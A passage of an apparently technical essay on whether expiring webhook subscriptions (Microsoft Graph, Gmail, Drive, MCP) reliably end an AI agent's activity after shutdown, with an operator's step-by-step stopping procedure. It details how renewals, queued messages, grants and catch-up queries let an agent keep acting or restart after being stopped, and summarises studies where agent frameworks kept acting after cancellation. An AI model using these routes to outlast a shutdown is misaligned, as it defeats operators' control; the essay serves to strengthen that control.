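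Graph limits listing subscriptions more tightly than renewing them. *Rate Limiting on Subscription Service* (Bachant, 2025) describes an app that repeatedly hit the limit of 25 list requests every 20 seconds. A system that lists all its subscriptions before each renewal could hit this limit long before the renewal limit.

Frequent renewal also creates more chances for software errors. Mixmax's *Adventures in the Gmail PubSub API* (2016) reports that the company's email software sometimes sent several watch calls for the same user at once. Mixmax expected from Google's documentation that repeated calls would have no extra effect, but simultaneous calls created duplicate subscriptions. Within days, notifications were arriving at more than 1,000 per second, and Mixmax had to shut the system off.

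For most companies, though, the main drawback of a short term is that it leaves less time to recover from a failure. Suppose the renewing system loses its connection for 40 minutes. If it renews seven-day subscriptions at half-term, all 10,000 survive. If it renews one-hour subscriptions every 30 minutes, each has 30 minutes left when its renewal falls due, so those due in the first 10 minutes of the failure expire before the connection returns. If renewals are evenly spread, that is a third of them, or about 3,300. The software then has to replace them and find out what it missed.

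### When renewals fail

Some systems can't repair a lapse without a person. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* documents a connector that copies a user's mail into a form that AI assistants can search. If Graph reports possible missed notifications, the connector fetches the missing mail automatically. But if the subscription expires because of a missed renewal, notifications stop until the user reconnects the inbox. With a one-hour term, users would presumably have to reconnect more often and would press for a longer term.

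A subscription can lapse without any software fault. *Creating and renewing your Microsoft Graph webhook subscriptions* describes a personal tool of Struyf's that tagged incoming emails containing trackers. At the time, Graph still limited mail subscriptions to almost three days and let only a signed-in user create or renew them, so Struyf had to visit a web page every two or three days to renew the subscription by hand. A separate program emailed a reminder whenever it was about to expire, but after a while Struyf stopped renewing it anyway.

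This is how a lease should work as a shutdown mechanism, because the subscription lasted only as long as a person chose to extend it. But Struyf saw the manual renewals as a drawback, and welcomed the change when Microsoft began letting apps renew mail subscriptions in their own name, because users would no longer have to do it themselves.

Software can also renew subscriptions incorrectly, as Pipedream's did when it reused Drive channel identifiers. According to the description user-1 quoted, the April 2024 fix also made Pipedream properly stop the previous channel. When Drive notifications failed again that July, people on the forum suspected the renewal code, but the cause was an outage at Google.

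Tcraw (2019) had a mail subscription on Graph that a scheduled task could no longer renew. Graph included the subscription in its list but returned a "not found" error for every request to extend or delete it. The error message contained a different identifier from the one in the request. The subscription disappeared when it expired, and new ones worked normally. In 2021, another developer reported the same problem with a Teams subscription and was waiting for it to expire. An operator in that position can only wait, so a shorter subscription lifetime would help her.

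### Notifications that stop before the expiry date

Notifications often stop before the subscription is due to expire. In *stopped receiving pub/sub notification*, a developer renewed a Gmail watch every day, as Google advises, and got a success response each time, but notifications still stopped after a day or two. In *Google drive watch channel not sending updates anymore*, several people describe Drive channels that delivered their opening message and then nothing, in one case for about a week. Another person sometimes received notifications, but too late to be useful.

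Microsoft Teams developers describe the same problem. Timoshyn (2024) reports renewing one-hour subscriptions every 30 minutes in *Frequent Interruptions in Graph API Subscriptions for MS Teams*. Graph accepted the renewals without errors, but some notifications never arrived. Reece (2026) had also automated renewal, but reports in *Clarification needed on webhook expiration behavior in Teams change notification documentation* that subscriptions still stopped delivering notifications.

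In most of these cases, nobody established whether the subscription had ended or the platform had failed to deliver. *Google Pub/Sub stops pushing events* describes a company whose Gmail notifications stopped for about 40 minutes on 27 July 2026, while mail kept arriving and the watches remained active. The whole backlog was then delivered in about 40 seconds. If the company had stopped an agent during the gap and left its receiver running, the silence would have looked like a successful shutdown.

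The post *Google Workspace Reporting Watch Request Auto Deletion* gives indirect evidence that a channel no longer existed. A developer's channels for Google's reports on Drive activity had stopped sending notifications before their expiry time. Google normally rejects a request that reuses an existing channel's identifier, but it accepted one that reused the identifier of one of these channels, which suggests that the old channel was gone. An operator with access to the agent's client might try the same test on a Drive channel, since there is no direct way to check whether one exists. If the request succeeds, it opens a new channel, so she should direct the notifications to an address of her own and stop the channel afterwards.

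People may take a long time to notice that notifications have stopped. The Pipedream customer with the Calendar channels was watching about a dozen calendars, and one had sent no notifications for several weeks before anyone noticed. The company had set up alerts for workflow errors, but they didn't catch the problem because a workflow that never starts can't produce an error.

### How often subscriptions lapse

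These reports are evidence that renewals fail and notifications stop, often without an error message, but they aren't enough to estimate how frequently this happens. People post on a forum when they lose notifications they wanted, but few would post about a subscription that outlived an agent by a week. The posts also don't include the number of subscriptions that worked normally over the same period.

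No published study seems to measure how often subscriptions lapse. Svix's *State of Webhooks Report 2023* (2023) surveyed companies that send webhook notifications and found that 67% of the services retry failed deliveries automatically. It covers what the services offer and does not measure how many subscriptions their customers fail to renew.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Alexey, a developer whose company received new-mail notifications from Graph and also read the same mailboxes directly as a backup. Comparing the two showed that 1% to 2% of roughly 5 million emails a day, or 50,000 to 100,000, never produced a notification, although the subscriptions were active and other emails to the same users did produce them. This is a much better basis for an estimate than a complaint about one mailbox, but it comes from one company and measures notifications lost on live subscriptions.

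Platforms could easily count lapsed subscriptions, since they store every expiry date, but they would have trouble distinguishing those abandoned deliberately from those that lapsed because a renewal timer failed.

### Notifications that arrive after the end

A notification can also arrive too late. Braband (2018) accidentally let some Graph subscriptions expire overnight, created new ones the next morning, and then deleted those while investigating why no notifications were coming. The following night, the receiver logged 38 notifications. All but one carried the identifiers of subscriptions that Braband had deleted by the previous afternoon. Braband concluded that Graph was processing notifications with a very long delay. The only answer in the discussion described a fault on 17 December, which can't explain messages that arrived on the night of the 13th.

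This is an old report of what was probably a malfunction, and it concerns deleted subscriptions more than expired ones. But some delay is normal. Microsoft gives a maximum of three minutes between a change and its notification for Outlook mail, and 60 minutes for OneDrive files. It doesn't say whether Graph still sends a notification if the subscription expires during that time. An operator should therefore keep the receiver off for at least a few hours after the expiry date.

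Late notifications sometimes come from a forgotten subscription. Nango advises customers to close the Calendar channel before deleting a user's connection if they want notifications to stop immediately. Nango stores the channel's identifiers with the connection, so a customer who deletes the connection first may lose the identifiers needed to close the channel and have to wait for it to expire.

A well-written receiver can reject notifications from such leftovers by checking a token. A program that opens a Calendar channel can supply this token, which Google repeats in every notification. Nylas explains that the token sometimes doesn't match the one the receiver has stored, because a channel from an earlier version of the software is still delivering. An operator who controls the receiver could replace the stored token when she stops the agent. The old channel would continue until its expiry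 date, but its notifications would no longer trigger anything. The secret string in Graph's notifications could serve the same purpose if the receiver checks it.

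## Which system does the renewing, and does it stop when the agent stops?

The wait for expiry begins only when renewals stop. Killing an agent's process stops them if that process sends the renewals itself. Renewals may continue if they come from a scheduled job, an integration company or a function triggered by the platform's own warnings.

### The agent renews in its own process

OpenClaw's Gateway renews its Gmail watch by default, so killing the Gateway and everything it started also ends the renewals. But the owner can turn off automatic renewal in the Gateway and run the renewing program separately, according to OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub*. Killing the Gateway would then leave the separate program running and renewing the watch. The Gateway's renewing program and the separate one can't run at the same time because they need the same network port, so an operator has only one to find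 on that machine.

Microsoft describes another design that ties renewal to use. Each copy of an app keeps a list of its subscriptions and calls a central function to renew any that are about to expire. If every copy closes, the renewal requests stop and the subscriptions lapse. However, copies can share a subscription, and a renewal requested by one extends it for all. If an agent shared a subscription with a colleague's open app, stopping the agent wouldn't end the subscription.

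### A separate scheduled job renews

Torq's *Workflow Template* renews a Graph subscription every day to monitor a company's Microsoft accounts for suspicious activity. If the job can't find the subscription, it creates another. If an operator stopped an agent and also deleted its subscription, a job built on this template would replace the subscription the next day.

People also build such jobs to work around faults. In *Microsoft Teams Trigger*, a user of the automation tool n8n found that its Teams trigger wasn't renewing its subscription, and built a second workflow that extends the Teams subscriptions by 72 hours every night. If switching off the original workflow left a subscription in place, the nightly workflow would keep extending it.

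Zapier offers accounting teams a ready-made flow that runs every hour. According to Zapier's *Keep accounting webhooks active to prevent missed events*, the flow refreshes webhook subscriptions, checks for existing ones before creating more, and alerts the IT department when a subscription fails. After a deliberate shutdown, that alert could prompt someone in IT to restore the subscriptions the operator had just removed.

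With any of these jobs, killing the agent has no effect on renewals. The operator has to find the job and stop it too.

### An integration company renews

Workato, which sells automation software to companies, calls a workflow a recipe. According to Workato's *SDK Reference*, the developer of a connection to another service writes separate functions to create, renew and delete a subscription:

- Workato runs the first when a customer starts the recipe. It can return an expiry time along with the details of the subscription.
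- Workato runs the second at that time. It renews the subscription and returns the next expiry time.
- Workato runs the third when the customer stops the recipe.

The reference gives Microsoft Graph as an example of a service that needs the renewal function. Workato's *How-to guides* call the deletion step crucial for keeping the other service free of leftover webhooks.

Renewal therefore ends when the customer stops the recipe. If the AI agent is a separate program that the recipe calls, killing the agent leaves the recipe running, and Workato keeps renewing the subscription. When the customer stops the recipe, Workato asks the platform to delete the subscription rather than waiting for it to expire. Restarting the recipe creates a new subscription, and Workato's *Outlook* page suggests that the recipe also picks up mail that arrived while it was stopped.

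Pipedream publishes its trigger code, so its process is easier to check. In Pipedream's *Changes to Specific Files from Google Drive API*, a timer on Pipedream's servers opens a new channel for each watched file, using OAuth tokens that Pipedream stores and refreshes. When a customer deactivates the trigger, the code stops every channel it has recorded. It also ignores notifications from any channel other than the current one, so a leftover channel can't start the workflow.

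Deactivating the trigger doesn't revoke Pipedream's access to the user's Drive, though. Pipedream asks for full access, which is more than it needs to open channels. A customer also can't rely on the trigger's status to tell whether a subscription exists. Pipedream kept reporting a trigger as active after its subscription had disappeared, according to *Why do Outlook triggers deployed via Connect stop working*.

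The customer supplies the renewal script, and Nango runs it on a schedule. Nango's example script for Outlook runs daily and renews any subscription with less than two days left. If the script requests seven days each time, it renews every five or six days, and a subscription lasts another one to seven days after the script stops.

The script renews subscriptions from a list of identifiers stored with the customer's connection. Nango tells customers to end a subscription by deleting it or letting it expire, and in either case to remove its identifier from the list so that the script stops trying to renew it.

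### The platform's warning sets off the renewal

Software that renews subscriptions in response to Graph's expiry warnings doesn't have to be running when a warning arrives. It can be a cloud function, a small program that a cloud provider starts when a request comes in and shuts down when it finishes.

Suppose the agent's developer gave Graph the address of a cloud function for lifecycle notifications. The function last renewed the Outlook subscription at 9:00 on Monday, for seven days, and the operator stops the agent at noon. The next renewal, following the steps that Microsoft sets out for these warnings, goes like this:

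1. Some time before 9:00 the following Monday, Graph sends a warning to the function's address. It contains the subscription's identifier and the secret string.
2. The cloud company starts the function.
3. The function acknowledges the warning with the code 202 and checks the secret.
4. It uses stored credentials to get a valid access token.
5. It sends Graph a PATCH request with an expiry time seven days ahead.
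6. Graph extends the subscription, and the function shuts down.

The cycle can continue for as long as the credentials work. If a warning came once a week and each run took two seconds, the function would run for less than two minutes a year. An operator checking the running programs would almost certainly miss it, and would find no scheduled job either. The best clue is in Graph's record of the subscription, which has a field for the lifecycle address, according to Microsoft's documentation.

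Graph may send warnings much more often than once a week, because it also sends one when the access token is about to expire. If the function requests another seven days each time, the subscription nearly always has close to seven days left. An operator who found and deleted the function would then have to wait almost a week for the subscription to expire.

Unique's Outlook connector renews this way, although it runs as a permanent server instead of a cloud function. According to Unique, when a warning arrives, the server extends the subscription to the next occurrence of an hour the operator has chosen. The subscription therefore needs renewing daily and should lapse within about a day of the server's shutdown. But the AI assistant that searches the mail is a separate program, so if the operator stops only the assistant, the server continues to renew the subscription and copy new mail.

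The server keeps its Microsoft credentials in encrypted storage. About every hour, it gets a new access token by using a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that stops working after about 90 days of inactivity, as Unique explains. That limit is unlikely to end the server's access after the assistant is shut down, because the server checks the mailbox's folders every five minutes by default, which should keep the refresh token active while the server runs.

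The University of Cambridge's *Add subscription renewal handling* describes a plan for the cloud-function version, in which a function on Google's cloud would renew its own subscription whenever a warning arrived, apparently for 24 hours at a time. The university already used the function to handle events from Entra, Microsoft's directory of user accounts. Because it would also receive the ordinary notifications, deleting it would stop both the receiver and the renewals.

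Developers can use a library instead of writing this code themselves. *MSGraphHelper* (metamoof, 2024) is an early version of one for Azure Functions, Microsoft's cloud-function service. It responds to Graph's warnings and also checks subscriptions at startup and every hour, renewing any with less than 36 hours left and recreating any that have expired.

The hourly check matters because warnings can fail to arrive, as they did for yan. *Channel-message change notification subscription stopped sending reauthorizationRequired event* describes another developer who renewed Teams subscriptions by 70 hours at every warning, until the warnings stopped. Without a backup timer, the subscription then lapses. An operator trying to shut down an agent might benefit from this fault but can't rely on it.

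That developer's app also renewed with a token issued to the app itself, so disabling an employee's account wouldn't have stopped the renewals. Disabling the account should stop renewals by Unique's server, which Unique says acts only on behalf of signed-in users.

Microsoft recommends that developers renew in response to warnings for subscriptions that deliver through Azure Event Grid, a service that passes events on to other programs. It advises setting the new expiry time at least three hours ahead, because otherwise another warning may follow soon after the renewal. One subscription can feed several programs through Event Grid, so renewing it for one program also keeps notifications going to the rest.

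On Google, the reminders from the Workspace Events API could start a function in the same way.

### What happens after noon on Monday

In the running example, the operator has stopped an agent that had an Outlook subscription, a Gmail watch and a Drive channel. The table applies if each lasts at most seven days and nothing creates a replacement after renewals stop.

| Renewing system | Receiver | Result |
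|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | All three subscriptions continue. New mail or an edited file can restart the agent at any time. |
| Running | Stopped | All three continue, but deliveries to the receiver fail. If somebody restarts it, the triggers work again. |
| Stopped | Running | The triggers keep working until the subscriptions lapse, by noon the following Monday at the latest. |
| Stopped | Stopped | Deliveries fail, and the subscriptions lapse by noon the following Monday. |

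If the renewing system has stopped but the receiver is still running, the subscription may never expire. The receiver may restart the agent, and if the agent renews its subscriptions when it starts, as OpenClaw's Gateway does with its Gmail watch, the wait for expiry begins again. The operator should therefore stop the receiver as well, even if she is sure that she has found the renewing system.

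If only the receiver has stopped, Pub/Sub's default limit of 31 idle days should eventually break Gmail's route to it. But some products let their owners remove this limit. EmailEngine's *Gmail Pub/Sub Integration* describes such a setting in EmailEngine, which connects other programs to mailboxes. The Outlook subscription would lapse within its term if Nylas is right that Graph tests the receiver at every renewal.

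### Tools that let agents renew for themselves

Agents can now set up these arrangements without a developer. The recipe for watching Drive files has had about 31,400 installs since it first appeared in March 2026, according to skills.sh. That figure suggests that the method is no longer obscure, though it doesn't measure how many agents hold subscriptions.

A related set of instructions, listed by Tessl, includes a command that renews either a named subscription or all those due to expire within a certain time, an hour by default. The instructions recommend running the command for all subscriptions with cron, the standard Unix scheduler, to "keep subscriptions alive".

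An agent that followed this advice would move renewal from its own process to a separate cron job, which would remain in place after the agent was killed. The leftover job would presumably also renew subscriptions that other agents had created under the same login, so it could keep their triggers working too.

Unique gives AI assistants a tool called reconnect_inbox, which creates a new subscription if the old one has expired. Unique instructs the user to call it, but an assistant can call it too. As long as the server's stored credentials still work, a restarted assistant could use a single request to replace an expired subscription. The server also has a tool called delete_inbox_data, which deletes the subscription along with the copied mail.

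### Making renewal depend on the agent's authorisation

Expiry works as a lease on an agent only if renewal depends on the thing the operator stops. The simplest way to arrange this is to renew inside the agent's own process and make sure nothing restarts it. Developers often have good reasons to keep renewal separate, such as not missing mail when the agent crashes. When renewal is separate, the renewing system needs to check whether the agent still has permission to run.

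The operator could keep a record of authorised agents where the agents can't change it. The renewing system would check this record before each renewal and let the subscription lapse if the agent wasn't listed or the system couldn't read the record.

In the cloud-function example, the check should run just before the function gets an access token. The operator removes the agent from the record at noon on Monday. When Graph's next warning arrives, the function finds no authorisation and shuts down without renewing. The subscription ends at 9:00 the following Monday. If the developer had chosen a one-hour term, the subscription would have ended by 13:00 on the day of the shutdown.

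A job that recreates missing subscriptions, like Torq's, should run the same check before creating one. The receiver should also run it before starting the agent, because otherwise the agent could restart in the days before the subscription expires.

A renewing system could instead check whether the agent is running, for example by looking for a signal the agent sends every minute. This would let a crashed agent's subscriptions expire. But an agent that restarted would pass the check, as would a malfunctioning one the operator was struggling to stop. A record that only the operator can change doesn't have this weakness.

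The entries in the record could also expire, so that a person would have to reapprove each agent every month. Subscriptions for forgotten agents would then end, much as Struyf's did when the manual renewals stopped.

Because of the check, a fault in the record could end the subscriptions of agents that should be running. With seven-day subscriptions renewed daily, the record could be unavailable for almost six days before any of them lapsed, compared with half an hour for one-hour subscriptions renewed every 30 minutes.

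Customers can add this check to their own scripts, including those Nango runs for them, but generally not to a vendor's renewal system. They can instead include the vendor's off switch in the shutdown procedure by stopping the recipe on Workato, deactivating the trigger on Pipedream, or deleting the mailbox connection on Unique's server. Giving each agent its own grant also helps, because the operator can then make one agent's renewals fail by withdrawing its permission, without cutting off the others.

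The check affects only the software that runs it, so another program with suitable permission could still renew the subscription. An operator can test for this on Graph before she needs to do a real shutdown. She notes the subscription's expiry time, stops the agent and everything she believes renews for it, and looks at the expiry time again after the next renewal would have been due. If it has changed, some other system is renewing the subscription.

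## Does a lapsed subscription show that the stopped system can no longer act?

A lapse shows only that one platform has stopped sending one set of notifications. Suppose the operator found every renewing system on Monday, and the agent's Outlook, Gmail and Drive subscriptions have all lapsed by noon the following Monday. Four things may still be in place:

- **The grant.** If somebody starts the agent's software again, it can still read the user's mail and files.
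- **Queued messages.** Pub/Sub can hold Gmail notifications for days after the watch ends, and a receiver that reconnects can collect them.
- **Work already begun.** The agent may have handed a job to another program before it stopped.
- **The ability to subscribe again.** A program that still holds the grant can create new subscriptions in seconds.

The grant can outlast the subscriptions by months. A forum thread, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, quotes Google's list of reasons a refresh token may stop working: the user revoked access, the user changed passwords and the token covers Gmail, the token went unused for six months, or the account requested too many tokens. The end of a Gmail watch isn't on the list. An agent stopped in January could therefore start again in May, obtain a new access token and watch the same mailbox.

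### Catching up after a silence

Developers want their software to recover from missed notifications, so the platforms let a program retrieve any changes made since its last check. Microsoft recommends doing this after Graph has paused or removed a subscription, because notifications during that time are lost. A lapse therefore delays an agent's work but doesn't necessarily cancel it.

On Graph, the program uses a delta query. For a mail folder, Microsoft's procedure works like this:

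1. The program asks for the messages in the folder, and Graph returns them, over several pages if necessary.
2. On the last page, Graph includes a link with a token that marks the current state of the folder. The program saves this link.
3. When the program next uses the link, Graph returns the messages that are new, changed or deleted since then, along with a fresh link.

The program needs a valid grant, but not a subscription, to make these requests. If the agent saved a link on Monday morning and a colleague restarts the agent three weeks later, it can request everything that happened in between.

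Gmail uses history numbers for the same purpose. According to Google's *Synchronize clients with Gmail*, a program passes the last number it saved to the history.list method, which returns all later changes. Messages also carry history numbers, so a program that lost its saved number could take one from a message it had already handled. On Drive, a program saves a token marking its place in the change log and later lists changes from there, oldest first. Google says each entry gives the current state of the file.

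An agent that catches up on missed work after a restart can do more harm than if it had acted on time. Suppose a client emails on the Tuesday after the shutdown to ask for a copy of a contract. The agent is off, so the user deals with the request herself, and by Friday she and the client have agreed on different terms. When a colleague restarts the agent three weeks later, it finds Tuesday's email and sends the client the old contract.

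### How far back a restarted program can reach

| Data | Limit |
|---|---|
| Microsoft directory objects, such as users and groups | 7 days |
| Outlook mail, events and contacts | No fixed limit |
| Gmail | Usually at least a week, but occasionally only a few hours |
| Google Drive change log | None for the saved token |

The Gmail figures come from Google's reference page for history.list. For Drive, Google says simply that the token "doesn't expire".

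These limits tell developers how long they can count on catching up. An operator needs to know the longest time after which a stopped system might still catch up, which is harder to establish. Google says Gmail's records often last longer than a week. For Outlook, Microsoft keeps the tokens in a cache and deletes the oldest when the cache is full. Vijay (2026), in *Delta Token Expiry on Microsoft Graph Mailbox Delta Query*, asked Microsoft for a definite lifetime, and a moderator answered that there isn't one and that even a fairly recent token may fail.

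The seven-day limit for directory objects isn't dependable either. Microsoft's *Duration of change tracking tokens for identity and education resources* (2020) announced that this limit was replacing a 30-day one. But Krishna later tested a two-week-old token and reported in *Expiry details for the DeltaToken Used in Delta query to track changes* that it still worked.

For some data, Graph also accepts a date in place of a saved token. Salmerón reports in *Delta Token DateTime Limit* that Graph accepted dates up to one day less than two months in the past and returned an error for older ones. A program that uses dates doesn't need a saved token, so deleting the agent's files wouldn't stop a new copy from catching up on missed changes.

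If a saved position is too old, the platform returns an error and the program has to read the data again from the start, which is slow but doesn't cancel the work. Software that compares the mailbox with its own records will find the messages that arrived while it was off. It will miss any that arrived and were deleted during that time, because Graph's first delta query omits items that were already deleted. Tuesday's email is still in the inbox, so the agent would find it.

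A developer can also make a program skip the gap. For directory objects and OneDrive files, Graph can supply a link that marks the present moment without returning older data. On Gmail, a program can start from the history number it gets with a new watch. An operator who expects to restart an agent should ask for this behaviour in advance. Deleting the agent's saved position alone could lead it to read old mail when it restarts. Google tells developers that a program connecting for the first time should retrieve as many of the most recent messages as it needs.

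Some triggers catch up without any special code. Microsoft's *Polling trigger* explains that Power Automate and the related service Azure Logic Apps save the position themselves and request all the data since the last check. These triggers have no subscription that could lapse. In *Turning off Flow and turning back on still create*, cdn4lf asked why a flow that had been off processed old events when it came back on. A Power Automate developer replied that this was "an important feature to avoid data loss", because it lets an owner disable a flow, correct it and run it over everything it missed. The developer said Microsoft would look at adding an option to discard the waiting data. Without such an option, a harmful flow that an operator switches off may still act on the events it missed once someone switches it back on.

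### When every stop signal succeeds

The agent can catch up only if somebody restarts it, but work it handed over before it stopped can go ahead without a restart. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines how an operator could establish that no such work remains.

They use the word carrier for anything that can keep, pass on or exercise an agent's authority, including credentials, running tasks, queued messages, timers, reservations and webhooks. A webhook counts because it can trigger an action long after the process that registered it has ended. A timer can do the same without any outside event.

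Their main counterexample involves a remote worker, a program that does jobs for several users. One user's permission, A, covers some of its work, and another's, B, covers the rest. The sequence is as follows:

1. Acting under permission A, an agent makes a reservation with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue, telling the worker to complete it.
2. The operator cancels the agent's task and receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded.
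3. She revokes the agent's token.
4. She confirms that the agent's process has exited.
5. The worker takes the message from the queue and completes the reservation.

The operator's three observations are correct, but none of them concerns the queue. Revoking the token doesn't help if the provider checked it when the agent made the reservation and doesn't check it again at completion. If the reservation was for a hotel room, the user could be charged for it after the agent appeared to have stopped.

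Deleting the worker would prevent the charge but also interrupt the legitimate work under permission B. If left alone, the worker might use permission B to finish A's work. Zhu and Wang allow a job to move from A to B only if B is sufficient by itself and the job stays exactly the same.

Their protocol first permanently records that permission A has ended, which prevents anyone from issuing new authority under it. Every service that could carry out an action then installs a fence, a check that rejects any further action under A. The fence works much like Jarmak's ownership numbers, which let the main copy of the code reject a change from a worker that has lost its task. If a service accepted an action before its fence was in place, the action stands, but the service must supply a receipt for it.

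The protocol also has to account for messages between services. One provider can report that it has nothing left to send and then send a message, while a second provider reports that it has received nothing just before the message arrives. Both reports were true when made, but the message can still trigger an action. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message an identifier and require evidence that its destination accepted it, that a fence rejected it, or that it expired.

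The protocol then returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** the evidence is complete, and nothing can cause a new action under the old permission.
- **Not quiescent:** there is evidence of something that still could, such as a live webhook or a message in transit.
- **Indeterminate:** nobody has found such a thing, but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

Evidence of a live carrier leads to a verdict of "not quiescent" even if other evidence is missing. Neither negative verdict becomes "quiescent" just because time has passed. A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't mean that every program is idle or that anyone has undone the agent's earlier actions.

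In the running example, if the operator knows that the Gmail watch has lapsed but that Pub/Sub still holds a notification for a receiver that could start the agent, the verdict is "not quiescent". If a vendor runs the queue and won't say what is in it, the verdict is "indeterminate". Most people would call the agent stopped in both cases, because its process is dead and nothing is happening.

### Expiry as one piece of evidence

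Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the clock is trustworthy and there are known limits on its error and on how long an expiry takes to have effect everywhere. The evidence must also cover any work that the expired permission or credential has already produced.

A lapsed subscription meets these conditions only in part. The platform enforces the expiry time by its own clock, which the agent can't tamper with. But Microsoft gives no limit for late notifications like those Braband received. Nor can an operator tell from the lapse what has happened to jobs that earlier notifications started. The lapse is good evidence that one source of new triggers has ended, but the operator needs other evidence about the queue, the grant and any work in progress.

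Expiry is most valuable where the platform offers little else. Zhu and Wang argue that a service can't support a verdict of "quiescent" if it offers no reliable status check, fence, expiry or final receipt. Two such services could look identical from outside, however long they were watched, while only one still had an action waiting. A Drive channel has no status check, but it has an expiry time. A GitHub webhook has no expiry date, but an administrator can look it up in the repository's settings.

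### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol in 17 cases. Seven of them concern an action that a worker has already scheduled when the controller tries to stop it. The worker attempts the action anyway:

| What the controller does | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement | 2 | The action goes ahead |
| Ends the permission but installs no fence | 1 | The action goes ahead |
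| Ends the permission and installs a fence | 2 | The fence rejects the action |
| Does the same, but the system restarts or a process has out-of-date information | 2 | The fence rejects the action |

The other ten cases cover matters such as missing evidence, messages in transit and work that moves to another permission. All 17 outcomes matched those Zhu and Wang had registered, and a separately written checker reached the same decisions from the recorded traces. They then altered traces in 44 ways, for example by making a message appear to be sent after the permission had ended. They recalculated the checksums each time so that a simple tampering check would miss the change. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

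These results show that the program follows its design, but not how Gmail or Graph would behave, because everything ran locally, with no network requests or real credentials, and the "actions" were entries in a file. Zhu and Wang tested cancellation directly but relied on argument for token revocation and process exit. Their general guarantee comes from a proof that assumes a complete list of the services involved and a working fence at every one that can carry out an action. Few operators could supply either for an agent that uses several companies' products. The counterexample is better supported because it needs only a queue that, like Pub/Sub, accepts a message before the operator revokes the token.

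*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) provides evidence of a similar gap in real software. None of the six widely used agent frameworks it tested reliably prevented further actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout. In some cases, a task's action took effect after the framework had reported that the task had stopped. Khan's remedy resembles a fence, in that every action has to pass through a separate program that can refuse it.

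### An order of work for the agent stopped on Monday

No single step deals with everything that could survive the shutdown. The operator could proceed as follows:

| Time | Step | What it covers that the other steps miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 12:00 | Stop the agent, its receiver and the renewing system | Software that would renew or replace subscriptions under a different grant |
| 12:15 | Delete the known subscriptions, including those in Pub/Sub | Queued messages, and notifications that could reach other receivers during the wait |
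| 12:30 | Revoke the agent's grants | Forgotten copies of the agent, which could otherwise catch up or subscribe again |
| At least until the following Monday evening | Wait out the longest possible remaining lifetime | Subscriptions that the operator doesn't know about or can't delete |
| After the wait | Check | Mistakes in the earlier steps, and other programs still doing the agent's work |

Deletion comes before revocation because it often requires the credentials that created the subscription. An operator who revokes the grant first may be unable to close a Drive channel and have to wait for it to expire. However, deleting first can let a forgotten copy of the agent keep working for another quarter of an hour. If the agent is doing serious harm, she should revoke the grant immediately, even though she may then have to wait for the subscription to expire.

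For Gmail, she calls the stop method and then deletes every Pub/Sub subscription that carried the agent's notifications, which also discards any messages waiting in them. If the topic itself stores messages, or failed deliveries go to a dead-letter topic, she has to clear those messages too.

Revocation is the only step that prevents a restarted agent from catching up. According to Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016), any request with a revoked token fails, and both users and administrators can revoke an app's access. After that, the agent can't use the history number it saved on Monday morning. She has to revoke its access at Microsoft separately. A password change isn't a safe substitute because, according to Google's list, it revokes only tokens that cover Gmail. A separate grant for Drive would survive.

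Revoking the agent's grants has no effect on a receiver that uses its own grants. If such a receiver gets a notification from a subscription the operator overlooked, it can still read the new mail and act on it. Revocation also doesn't cancel a job that the agent handed to another service at 11:55. The operator has to find and cancel that job in the other service.

The wait should start at 12:30, when she revoked the grants, because an overlooked system could have renewed a subscription at 12:29. The three subscriptions in the example last at most seven days, so any she failed to delete should expire by 12:30 the following Monday. Waiting a few more hours allows for late notifications.

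That calculation covers only the kinds of subscription she knows about. To allow for others, she should check what the grants permitted. If the Microsoft grant also covered OneDrive, the agent could have created a subscription there that lasts 29 days and 9 hours, and she would have to wait until 21:30 on a Tuesday more than four weeks later. If a vendor runs the Pub/Sub subscription and won't delete it, a Gmail notification could remain there for seven days after the watch expires, or for 31 days if the vendor has extended the storage time. Waiting won't stop a GitHub webhook, so she has to delete or deactivate it.

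For the final check, she can list the remaining subscriptions on Graph, reading every page of results. Gmail and Drive have no such list, so she has to test them. She puts a program that only records messages at the receiver's old address, then sends an email to the user's Gmail account and edits a file that the agent used to watch. For Gmail, she also has to attach a new Pub/Sub subscription to the old topic, since she deleted the previous one.

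If no notifications arrive, the cause may be a platform fault. To help rule this out, she can create her own Gmail watch and Drive channel beforehand on a separate test account, and make similar changes there. If her receiver gets notifications and the agent's old address gets none, the agent's subscriptions have probably ended. She should stop her own watch and channel afterwards.

This test doesn't cover receivers at addresses she doesn't know about, so she should also look for unexplained results, such as sent mail that the user didn't write or files that nobody remembers editing. If she finds any, something is still acting and she has to return to the first step. If she finds none but a vendor can't say whether its queue still holds the agent's messages, the verdict remains "indeterminate". Another week of silence wouldn't change that unless the vendor can show that its queue discards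 messages within a week.

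## Do the protocols being built for AI agents require renewal?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI application, called the client, sends requests in a standard form to a program called an MCP server, which connects it to a service such as Notion or GitHub. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

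MCP handles notifications in two ways, and only one involves renewal. The core protocol sends them over an open connection, which closes when the client shuts down. An optional extension called MCP Events also allows webhooks. Smithery, a company that connects applications to MCP servers, has built a version of the webhook part in which every subscription expires unless the subscriber renews it. It gives 30 minutes as an example of a suitable term, compared with seven days for a Gmail watch. This term covers only the subscription between the MCP server and the subscriber. The server usually needs its own subscription to the underlying service, and that subscription may last much longer.

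### Notifications that end with the connection

Until July 2026, a client could ask a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server to report changes to a resource, such as a file, and cancel later with a separate request. The July release replaced both requests with one called subscriptions/listen, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client lists the kinds of change it wants reported, and the server sends the notifications as one long reply. This reply stays open until the client cancels it, according to the MCP documentation.

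If the client stops running, the server can no longer deliver the stream to it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules for closing a stream, when the client and server run on the same machine and exchange text directly, the server keeps no record of subscriptions between connections. According to the guide to the MCP kit for Python, events published while no client is connected are not queued. Earlier versions of MCP let a client reconnect and collect messages it had missed, but the July release removed that feature.

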